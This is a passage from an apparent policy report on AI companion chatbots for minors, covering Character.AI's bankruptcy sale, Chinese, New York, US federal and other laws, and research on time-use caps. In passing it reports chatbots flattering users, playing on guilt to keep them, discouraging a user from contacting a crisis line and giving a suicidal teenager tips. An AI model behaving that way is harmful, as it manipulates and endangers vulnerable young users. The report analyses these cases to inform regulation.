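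The two-hour stage ended on 25 November 2025, so a minor whom the age model caught in January presumably lost access to chat all at once. Researchers could use the company's records to compare how these users fared with how users of similar habits fared after four weeks under the two-hour cap. The comparison would be imperfect because the users caught later had mostly given a false age and might differ in other ways. The company could have run a better test by randomly assigning teenagers to a two-week or an eight-week reduction.

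### Bankruptcy and the sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and told users that it would wind the platform down if it found no acceptable buyer. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filings, the business would have been unsustainable even without its very large legal costs. By August it was losing $8 to 9 million a month. The half a million dollars that minors might have brought in was small by comparison, so the ban almost certainly did not cause the bankruptcy.

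The company settled several families' lawsuits in 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Garcia also settled, and the court dismissed the case in October, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). These cases will therefore not produce a verdict on whether the chats caused the deaths.

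Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, agreed to pay more than $32 million for the platform in the early December auction. Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

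Under the terms of the sale, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. Teenagers whom the company has on record as minors therefore stand to lose the old chats and Stories that the ban had left them, unless the buyer builds something new for them. Character.AI did not say in its announcement what would happen to the accounts left behind. Adults keep their characters and chat histories, and so, presumably, does any 15-year-old who registered as an adult and whom the age model missed. The sale would then treat teenagers who gave their real age worse than those who lied, and it would give the new owner the private conversations of children who got past the age checks.

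Before the auction, dozens of state attorneys general objected to the sale and asked the court to exclude sensitive data and the models the company had trained on it. Jones supports the request, pointing out that deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, obtained an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built on data from children under 13. The promise about minors' accounts would meet only part of the states' request, because the sale includes the AI models.

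Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain the platform's safety standards, but the ban on chat for under-18s began as one company's decision, and a new owner could reverse it where no law requires it. *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for writing such duties into law instead of relying on voluntary commitments. The sale strengthens that argument. The buyer will also have a motive to let teenagers back in because the platform has never covered its costs, although at Character.AI's prices and computing costs, more users would only have meant larger losses.

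## Laws on AI companions for minors

Character.AI voluntarily banned minors from chat, and its new owner could let them back in. Lawmakers have begun to make such limits compulsory, but few have chosen a usage cap. Since July 2026, China has barred companies from offering minors a virtual partner or relative. New York will ban twelve chatbot features for minors from January 2027, and a bill in the US Senate would keep under-18s off AI companions altogether. Most of these measures either have no rule on time spent or require only a reminder, though California's new law is the main exception.

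### China's ban on virtual partners and relatives

Five Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026. The rules cover AI that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. Lawyers at Han Kun treat continuity as the deciding test (段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*). The rules mainly target long-term companionship and don't cover a single chat with a customer service bot.

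Article 14 bars companies from providing minors with "virtual intimate relationship" services, such as virtual relatives or partners, even with a parent's consent. Companies may offer minors other human-like services, but they need the consent of a parent or guardian if the child is under 14. A 15-year-old can therefore talk to an AI mentor without a parent's agreement. It is less clear whether the same teenager may have an AI best friend, because the article names relatives and partners but doesn't define which other relationships count as intimate.

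Companies must also build a minor mode, with options that include time limits and regular reminders of reality, though the Measures set no number of hours. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. When a company identifies a user as a minor, it must switch the account to minor mode or take other measures that state rules allow, and must provide a way to appeal. The December 2025 draft would have required the switch on suspicion alone. The final wording should catch fewer adults by mistake, but it gives companies more room to take no action when a user is probably 15.

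The Measures kept the draft's reminder after long use. Companies must prompt users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), describe this as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence. But the Measures state it in a separate sentence without that condition, so it seems to apply to every user, including adults.

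The draft allowed emotional companionship for minors if a guardian explicitly consented, according to GMT8 Press' *Cyberspace Administration* (2025). The final text replaces this consent rule with a ban wherever the relationship is intimate. The draft also banned services that simulate family members for elderly users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final text drops that ban and asks companies only to guide and warn elderly users.

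The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. Authorities also have stronger powers, and can suspend new registrations or shut the service down. App stores must check a companion app's safety assessment before listing the app.

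### Why China did not simply cap the hours

China allows minors three hours of online games in an ordinary week, but it bans virtual girlfriends for them. The regulator's stated reasons, as reported by the state broadcaster CGTN, are general concerns about minors' mental wellbeing, data security and bias, and they don't explain why it chose a ban over a time limit.

Chinese commentators come closer to an explanation. 段 and colleagues write that the Measures are aimed at manipulation through simulated feeling, and that human-like AI is acceptable in itself. They worry that a companion that is always patient and positive may change what users expect of real people. In an interview with Legal Affairs Reference, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan, of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, describes how such a relationship develops.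 The company gives the chatbot a persona and a memory to keep it consistent between conversations. The user comes to trust it and confides more. This gives the chatbot more personal information to use, and it may play on guilt when the user tries to leave.

If this account is right, the harm builds up over many conversations, and a cap would slow it without changing its nature. Complaints about games were largely about the time they took, which a cap limits directly. However, Xin only outlines the studies and theory behind the account, and it doesn't show that a virtual partner harms every teenager, or that an hour a week with one would harm many.

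A ban on a type of product is also easier to check than a cap, because an inspector can see from the menu whether an app offers minors a virtual boyfriend. A cap requires companies to count minutes, and a child who runs out of time can move to another app. Under the Measures, a company must assess a service's safety before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. However, the company still has to know who is a minor, so a child using a grandmother's account can get around the ban as easily as the gaming cap. A teenager can also ask an approved "study partner" to act as a boyfriend, which only a filter on live conversation would stop.

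The government also gives up little by imposing the ban. The same Measures encourage companies to expand AI services for children's care, companionship for the elderly and cultural communication. By forbidding the relationships that parents are likely to dislike most, the government can promote the rest of the industry. That seems at least as likely a reason for the ban as any finding about what caps can do.

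### New York's twelve features

New York's feature ban is so broad that it comes close to banning minors from companion apps. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

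The law applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That includes both ChatGPT and Character.AI, so the law does not need to distinguish companions from general chatbots. It lists what these systems may not do with a minor.

| Group | What the law bans |
|---|---|
| Posing as a person | Suggesting that it is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions; misleading minors about being a machine without feelings |
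| Acting out a relationship | Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure; offering personal opinions or emotional appeals; any other simulated companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation |
| Drawing the user in | Flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions about the user's emotions; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails |
| Remembering | Using health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session |
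| Dangerous content | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; sexually explicit material |

The law exempts customer service bots, tools for efficiency, research or technical help, and systems that businesses use internally. The first two are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics, so the law covers a chatbot that helps with algebra and will also talk about a break-up.

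A company may provide the banned features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and doesn't know that the user is a minor. A company that never checks ages must therefore treat everyone as a minor, but one that runs a proper check may provide the features to a 16-year-old who passes it undetected. Until the state issues detailed rules, a company can accept a user's word that they are under 18 but not that they are over 18. It must offer at least two ways to check age, one of which either doesn't use government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the company, and it must delete the data immediately after the check.

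New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. If a court counted each affected child as one violation, a company could owe up to $25 million for 1,000 New York teenagers, far more than the maximum fine in China.

Some of the bans cover much more than harmful conduct. Read literally, the law stops a chatbot from playing a Roman soldier for a 13-year-old's history homework, because the soldier is a fictional human character. A chatbot also can't give its own opinion of a pupil's essay, even if the pupil asks. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

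The limit on memory could backfire more seriously. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been cutting herself, and on Tuesday she asks how to get blood out of a shirt. The chatbot would respond better if it could use Monday's conversation, but the law forbids this with no exception for safety. The attorney general can issue regulations and might use them to fix this problem. Still, the limit does more than any other provision in the law to counter the gradual attachment that Xin describes, because a character without a memory can't carry on a relationship from one week to the next.

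An earlier article, *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026), argued that American law left users to decide how close to get to an AI and intervened only in extremes such as suicide, while China built social values into the design. That comparison used China's draft and the earlier laws of New York and California. It no longer fits New York, whose new law regulates flattery, opinions and affection more closely than China does. China still lets a 15-year-old talk to a flattering AI tutor, provided the flattery is not excessive enough to foster dependence.

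### Two bills in the US Senate

The GUARD Act would go further than New York by banning minors from AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The details here come from U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley's proposed substitute for the original bill.

The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and also meets one of two conditions. The first is that it shows lasting affection or attachment to the user, or takes part in exchanges where the user discloses emotions. The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. Character.AI clearly meets the second condition. ChatGPT might meet the first whenever a user says they feel low and it replies kindly,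 depending on whether a kind reply "simulates" emotional interaction. Hong Yanqing's proposed definition for China raised the same difficulty. A broad reading would bar 17-year-olds from nearly every general chatbot, while a narrow one would leave out the services where most minors have personal conversations.

The GUARD Act would also treat adults more strictly than New York does. On the day it took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved to be an adult. They could not rely on a birth date alone, and they would have to repeat the check periodically. An adult who refused the check would lose the companion entirely, whereas in New York that person will still have a chatbot without the twelve features.

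The Act would set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. Separate criminal provisions would cover all chatbots, not only companions, and would fine anyone who knowingly or recklessly offered one that draws minors into sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill themselves. The Act would take effect 180 days after enactment and would not override state laws that protect users at least as well.

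U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act 2.0*, from Senators Jon Husted and Andy Kim, would let minors keep their companions under restrictions. It sorts chatbots into tiers by purpose:

| Tier | Kind of chatbot | Main rules for minors |
|---|---|---|
| I | Education, such as tutoring | A reminder every three hours that it is not human |
| II | Friendship or companionship | The same reminder every hour; a pop-up suggesting a break every 90 minutes; no memory of earlier conversations |
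| III | Therapy or similar support | Use only under a licensed professional's supervision; a break pop-up every hour |

Minors would also have to give a parent's contact details to open an account, and parents would get controls to monitor and limit use. Companies would have to take reasonable measures to stop any of these chatbots from simulating a romance with a minor. The bill would ban memory in companions, but unlike New York's law, it would let companies keep any information they need to comply, which could include a record of suicidal remarks.

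The bill has two weak points. It requires age checks to include a date of birth but doesn't clearly require proof of it. Its definition also covers only chatbots whose main purpose is education or companionship, which seems to leave out ChatGPT.

### California, Britain and Australia

California has moved from break reminders towards stronger controls. *SB 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires companion services to remind known minors, at least every three hours of continuous chat, to take a break. The same autumn, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. According to DLA Piper (2025), it would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots could not foreseeably cause certain harms, and Newsom said the bill might amount to a ban on children's use. *SB 1119* (California Legislature, 2026), which Newsom signed on 10 September, replaces part of SB 243.

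The new law requires developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did about them and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Associated Press). It also requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and it imposes time limits on minors (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). A legislative analysis of an earlier version described these as default limits that only a parent could change (California Legislature), the design Virginia tried for social media.

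In June 2026, the British government announced plans to bar under-18s from sexualised chatbots, together with a ban on social media for under-16s. The chatbot measure deals with content, so a 12-year-old could presumably still use an AI companion that avoids sexual conversation. The social media ban, due to start in May 2027, could bar a 14-year-old from Snapchat but seems not to cover AI companions.

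Australia relies on industry codes overseen by eSafety. Since March 2026, these have required AI services to keep sexually explicit and self-harm material from children, but they don't stop a teenager from having an affectionate companion. Their obvious weakness is age assurance, since eSafety found no meaningful checks on the four companion services it examined. On such services, the codes protect a child who lies about their age only if the service filters content for everyone. Herbert and colleagues surveyed people about sexual images and chats in February and March 2026, and their results can serve as a baseline for a repeat survey to show whether the codes have made a difference.

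### How the laws use time

The Chinese and American measures differ most in whether they limit hours at all.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Limit on time |
|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | In force since July 2026 | Reminder every two hours for all users; minor mode must offer a time limit |
| California, SB 243 | Passed in 2025 | Reminder every three hours for known minors |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026 | Time limits for minors |
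| New York, S. 9051-B | In force from January 2027 | None |
| GUARD Act | Approved in committee | None |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Introduced | Break pop-up every 60 or 90 minutes; parents can limit use |

The prompts to take a break or watch the time will rarely appear. American children who had used a chatbot on the day before the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey spent about an hour on it in total, and the shortest interval for such a prompt on an ordinary companion is 90 minutes. The intervals also count only continuous use. A boy who talks to a companion for 80 minutes at a time, four times a day, would spend more than five hours on it without seeing one of these prompts, though the CHAT Act would remind him after an hour that his companion is not human. Users can also close the prompts, as teenagers do on Instagram and TikTok.

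None of the measures in the table sets a curfew, although late-night chat is one of the main worries about companions and British families found an evening curfew the easiest limit to keep. Parents could perhaps set one through the controls that China and the CHAT Act require, but it would again cover only children whose parents use those controls.

### The case for bans, and the replies

Supporters of bans argue that companions exploit a weakness children can't be expected to overcome. The GUARD Act's findings say that companions can "manipulate emotions and influence behavior" in ways that take advantage of minors' stage of development, and list grooming, addiction and self-harm among the dangers. If so, it makes little sense to let children decide for themselves, and letting parents decide may not work either. Newsom said "parents can't compete" with the technology behind social media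 and chatbots. Hochul promised that minors in New York would no longer have access to "chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

The politicians' main evidence is a small number of deaths. At the signing, Hochul read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he meant to kill himself. California named its law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the Assembly, cites the same case, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. These cases are good evidence that safeguards failed, but they can't show how often safeguards fail.

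They are also poor evidence for a ban limited to companion apps, because Raine was using a general chatbot. New York's law would have covered his conversations, but the CHAT Act probably would not have. The GUARD Act's access ban would have covered them only under the broad reading of its definition, though its criminal provisions might have applied. Raine's death is therefore a stronger argument for rules on how every chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager, which California and New York both have, than for a ban on apps with characters.

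Opponents reply that bans take away something useful. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, opposes bans for this reason, and Newsom's 2025 veto was based on a similar concern.

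This objection applies only partly to a feature ban. A New York teenager can still tell a chatbot about a bad day and get a sensible reply, since the law allows a direct response to what the user says. The teenager loses the chatbot's claim of friendship and its memory. That will be a real loss for some, particularly the lonely teenagers who are most drawn to companions. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot without these features comforts them as well. The objection is much stronger against the GUARD Act, which would leave under-18s without even a reduced version of a companion.

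### Age checks, vague terms and free speech

The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, opposed an earlier version of the New York bill, arguing that it would put all users behind an age check and that it contradicted itself by defining a minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18 while requiring companies to check everybody. The final law keeps both provisions, but they are compatible because the check determines whether a company may offer the features, while the knowledge standard protects a company that checked honestly and got a user's age wrong. The law also doesn't force anyone to go through a check, because a company can give unchecked users the restricted version. The privacy objection to age checks carries more weight against the GUARD Act, whose blanket freeze would make millions of adults prove their age to restore accounts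 they already have.

The Business Council also warned that pupils from poorer families, who use AI in place of private tutors, would suffer most if companies withdrew their tools. The law doesn't require withdrawal, since an AI tutor can explain fractions without claiming to be a friend. But companies had only nine weeks between the signing and the start date, the law's terms are vague, and each violation could cost $25,000. Some may decide that blocking minors in New York is safer than working out what counts as flattery. Character.AI had already decided to close its chat to minors rather than rely on better filters.

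The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this argument about a different Californian law of the same day, which requires social media companies either to drop "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for under-16s or to keep that age group off the platform. The foundation said the definition was so broad that the law would in effect ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from "essential information and experiences" (quoted by Lecher). It was not objecting to the chatbot law, but New York's list of features is open to the same criticism. The attorney general can narrow the terms by regulation, which is the best reply to the critics, but until that happens they have the stronger argument.

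Time limits attract fewer specific objections, partly because so few of these laws include them. Ambrose's complaint that lawmakers are copying failed ideas from social media is fair when applied to the pop-ups, which resemble the prompts that barely changed teenagers' use of TikTok. It does not apply in the same way to a default limit that only a parent can change, because nobody has yet been able to enforce one on a large scale. The legality of such a default is uncertain after the ruling against Virginia, though a law on chatbots might not need the exemptions that weighed heavily in that case.

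Bans on features raise their own free speech problem. When a Florida family sued Character.AI, the company argued that the First Amendment protects what a language model writes. According to 段 and colleagues, the court did not accept this at an early stage and was willing to treat the app as a product with a defective design. New York's law, however, defines most of its unsafe features by what the chatbot's "outputs" express, such as opinions, flattery or emotional appeals. A company could argue that the law regulates the content of speech rather than design, which would put the state in a weaker position than the Florida family. Bans on sexual material for minors and on encouraging suicide would be easier to defend.

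### Enforcement so far

China's new rules are less than five months old and New York's have not taken effect, so enforcement so far has relied on older, more general laws. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million, as 段 and colleagues note. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and in October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection laws, according to Levy.

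These cases suggest that regulators can act against the worst conduct without a companion law, though a specific law makes a case simpler. Eight states have to persuade a court that ChatGPT's behaviour was unfair or deceptive, whereas from January New York will only have to show that a chatbot told a minor it loved them and that the company had not properly checked the user's age. The lawsuits also show a limit on what states can do alone. President Trump has warned them not to regulate AI, and governors acknowledge that Congress could do more.

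New York could soon provide better evidence than any other place. Its law starts on a fixed date, covers general chatbots as well as companion apps, and doesn't apply to teenagers in New Jersey or Connecticut. Researchers could survey teenagers on both sides of the state line before and after January and compare how they feel and how they use chatbots, which was impossible with Australia's nationwide ban. The first survey would have to happen before the law starts, in less than a month. The comparison will also fail if companies apply New York's rules nationwide to avoid running two versions.

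## How far the gaming evidence carries over to AI companions

China and South Korea limited games mainly because they thought children were playing for too long or too late at night. A cap on AI companions can help in the same way only if the harm grows with time spent on them, and the evidence for that is weak. Distressed teenagers do use chatbots more, but the distress often seems to come first. Companions also differ from games in ways that make limits easier to get around, and most of those differences are reasons to prefer rules on how chatbots behave with minors over limits on hours.

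### Does the harm grow with time?

Most minors who use chatbots would never reach a cap. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, analysed records from a parental monitoring app that logs when a child is typing into another app. Of the 6,488 American children and teenagers tracked from September 2024 to April 2025, 2,072 had used a generative AI app. The median user spent about 11 seconds a day typing into one. The mean was 2.4 minutes because a few children typed far more, including one who averaged almost three hours a day.

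The logs understate how long children chat because they mostly leave out time spent reading replies, and chatbots have spread since the logs were recorded. The hour that American children reported to the Youth AI Safety Institute is much higher, partly because it covers only children who had used a chatbot the day before. But even if children spent ten times as long as the logs show, the average user would spend only 24 minutes a day on AI apps. The case for a cap therefore depends on whether the hours harm the few who use these apps heavily.

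Few researchers have followed teenagers for long enough to show how far the gaming evidence carries over to AI companions. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, found that most studies of young people survey them only once and so can't separate cause from effect. They judged that symptoms of depression and anxiety lead to heavier AI use more consistently than AI use leads to worse symptoms.

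That judgement rests largely on one study. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, aged 13 on average, in the spring and autumn of 2022. Those who were more anxious or depressed in the spring were more dependent on AI by the autumn, apparently because they used it to escape their problems or to find company. Dependence in the spring did not predict more anxiety or depression in the autumn. However, the researchers defined AI broadly enough to include voice assistants, and the data predate most of today's companions. Half a year may also be too short for a slow harm to appear.

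The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, more recently surveyed 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17. Those who turned to AI when in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). JED's head of research said the data can't show whether the AI use or the poor mental health came first. Maheux told NPR that other researchers' preliminary results suggest that struggling children seek out AI, which may then make things worse.

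What young people use chatbots for seems to matter more than how long they use them. In the research that Nagata and colleagues reviewed, the link with poor mental health was strongest when people used AI for social or emotional needs. Using it for learning or looking things up generally had no link with poor mental health, and was sometimes linked with better mental health. A cap on all chatbot time would therefore restrict homework as much as social and emotional use.

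The best-known figures on time spent with chatbots come from adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. With starting levels accounted for, people who used ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with real people. The coefficient for dependence was about three times the one for loneliness (0.10 on a one-to-five scale and 0.03 on a one-to-four scale).

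However, the researchers assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of topic, not to longer or shorter use. In the abstract on the Media Lab's website, Fang and colleagues report that those assignments had no significant effects, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Those people may have used it more because they were already struggling. The trial also provides little evidence about caps, because the average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, well below the hour or two at which a cap would start to apply.

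A trial from November 2026 tested cause and effect by randomly assigning time away from AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants to enforce this. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw other people in person more often, but mood and general wellbeing did not change. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. That figure is less reliable because 24% of the two-week group and 34% of the one-day group had stopped answering by then.

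People who used ChatGPT for more time each day gained no more from stopping than people who used it less, but those who had held an account for longer did gain more. This suggests that the benefit depends more on how long someone has been using ChatGPT, which a cap doesn't change, than on how much they use it each day. Even if the benefit did grow in proportion to the time removed, a cap that cut use by two-fifths would reduce loneliness by only 0.04 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 20,000 participants to detect that reliably. But these adults mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and the effect could be larger for a teenager who confides in a character every night.

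*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a companion app, and then 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing. People who kept up intensive use did report slightly lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with others in person, but the indirect effects through continued use were only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The second survey measured use, in-person contact and wellbeing at the same time, so some people may have used the app more because they had fewer friends around.

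One of their findings does support limiting time. People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start used it more for companionship a year later, whatever their original reason for using it. The hours may matter less because they are harmful in themselves than because they let an attachment form. If so, a cap would help new users most, but most proposals target children who already spend hours on these apps.

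In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, researchers followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who used chatbots more became lonelier. With a broader and more stable measure, they found that chatbot use did not predict later loneliness, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The broader measure deserves more weight, though the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

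*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of a companion with a game. It randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). People assigned to a companion differ from those who seek one out, so the trial can't rule out serious dependence in a minority, but it doesn't support the idea that companions are more addictive than games for most people.

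The benefits a limit would take away are just as uncertain. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a randomised study of 296 first-semester students. Only those who texted another student each day for two weeks became less lonely. Chatting with a supportive AI "friend" helped no more than writing one sentence in a journal. By contrast, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness (2026)* found that a companion eased loneliness about as much as interacting with a person did.

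Better evidence on teenagers may take some time. *Guiding Adolescents' Appropriate Use of AI for Emotional Support* (Chen, Hu and Liu, 2026) is a registered experiment that teaches students how to use AI for emotional support and tracks them over several months. It is due to end in December 2027, and it tests advice rather than a usage limit.

### Harm in a single conversation

Some harms take very little time. Nagata and colleagues cite several studies in which chatbots encouraged risky, antisocial or otherwise harmful behaviour, including in conversations with adolescents. They also cite research on sycophantic AI, which flatters and agrees too readily, in which people were surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict after a single conversation. The Character.AI character that discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line did so without months of attachment.

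A cap does little about this kind of harm because most of the exposure happens within the time it allows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one personal conversation in a thousand contains a dangerous reply, and a girl has three such conversations a week, each lasting 15 minutes. Over a year she has about a 14% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply. A cap of an hour a day would not change that, because she never reaches the cap. A filter that catches four in five dangerous replies would cut her risk to about 3%. The same pattern holds for any harm that can happen to a light user.

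The length of a single conversation could still matter. OpenAI's admission about long conversations suggests that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. If they do, a limit on the length of each conversation would be more useful than a limit on hours per day.

A feature ban restricts what a chatbot says, and it can cover tone as well as dangerous content. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested tone with 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents. Everyone read two conversations in which a chatbot advised a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always be there. In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI doesn't have feelings.

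The children felt closer to the warm chatbot than to the plainer one, rating their emotional closeness 3.6 out of 5 against 2.8. They also found it more human and trusted it more. Children who preferred the warm chatbot had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than the others. Parents were more likely than children to prefer the plainer one.

The researchers conclude that children found both styles similarly helpful, which would mean a law like New York's could remove the affection without losing the support. That may be too optimistic. The average helpfulness ratings were 4.3 and 3.9, and the researchers treat a smaller gap in trust as a real difference. The children also only read the conversations. Someone who had talked to a warm chatbot for a year would notice the change far more, and the children who like warmth most are the most likely to look for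 it elsewhere.

### When a limit pushes children elsewhere

Whether a limit does more good than harm depends partly on where the lost time goes. Set the harm from a service before a rule at 1, and assume that harm is proportional to use. The rule removes a share *c* of that use, so 1 − *c* stays where it was. A share *d* of the removed use moves to an unregulated service, where each minute is *r* times as harmful. The rest stops. The harm that remains is:

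1 − c + (c × d × r)

The rule removes harm of *c* and adds harm of *c* × *d* × *r*, so it helps only if *d* × *r* is below 1. The size of *c* affects only how much the rule helps or hurts. If a quarter of the removed time moves elsewhere, the rule helps only if the unregulated service is less than four times as harmful as the regulated one.

The table compares a ban with a cap. The ban removes more use, but more of that use moves elsewhere because children can't get any of what they want on the original service. The last column adds a feature ban, which drives away some users and also makes each remaining minute less harmful, by 60% in this table.

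| Harm per minute elsewhere (r) | Access ban (c = 0.8, d = 0.3) | Cap (c = 0.4, d = 0.1) | Feature ban (c = 0.3, d = 0.3, remaining use 60% less harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same) | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

All of these inputs are invented. With them, the ban does better than the cap if the unregulated service is less than twice as harmful, and worse if it is more than twice as harmful. Above about 3.3 times as harmful, the ban leaves children worse off than no rule at all. The feature ban does best throughout, but only because of the assumption that the withheld features cause most of the harm. If they caused less than about 29% of it, the cap would do better at *r* = 2.

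None of the studies above measured *d* or *r* for AI companions. Zhao and colleagues blocked the alternatives, so their participants had little chance to switch. The closest figure from gaming is the 23% of heavy Chinese players who turned to games without limits when they couldn't play, but that is a share of children, not of minutes. Researchers could estimate *d* from phone logs before and after a ban. They could estimate *r* by holding matched test conversations on both kinds of service and counting the dangerous replies, although that would miss slower harms such as attachment.

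A single average for *r* can also hide which children are harmed. Suppose 30% of the removed time moves elsewhere, two-thirds of it to general chatbots that are half as harmful and one-third to small apps that are four times as harmful. For every 100 units of harm the rule removes, the general chatbots add back 10 and the small apps 40. The rule still reduces harm overall, but the children who end up on the small apps are much worse off. If they are also the loneliest, as the preferences in the experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang suggest, the average will make the rule look better than it is.

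### Where companions differ from games

Unlike limits on games or social media, limits on AI companions mostly don't cut into time with friends, because a teenager who loses a companion can still message classmates. Teenagers may even spend the freed time with people. Zhao's participants saw others in person more often, and some said they asked friends or relatives questions that they would otherwise have put to AI. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes teenagers doing the opposite, asking chatbots for validation after an argument with a partner, or for homework help instead of contacting a classmate. Banning access to companions should therefore harm teenagers' social lives less than banning access to games or social media.

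But a limit on games is also easier to enforce because it applies to a player's friends. A boy has less reason to borrow his father's account if his team can't log in, and the college students in Barwick's study used their apps less once their younger friends were under a cap. An AI companion works just as well when none of a child's classmates has one, so a ban on companions has to rely more heavily on age checks.

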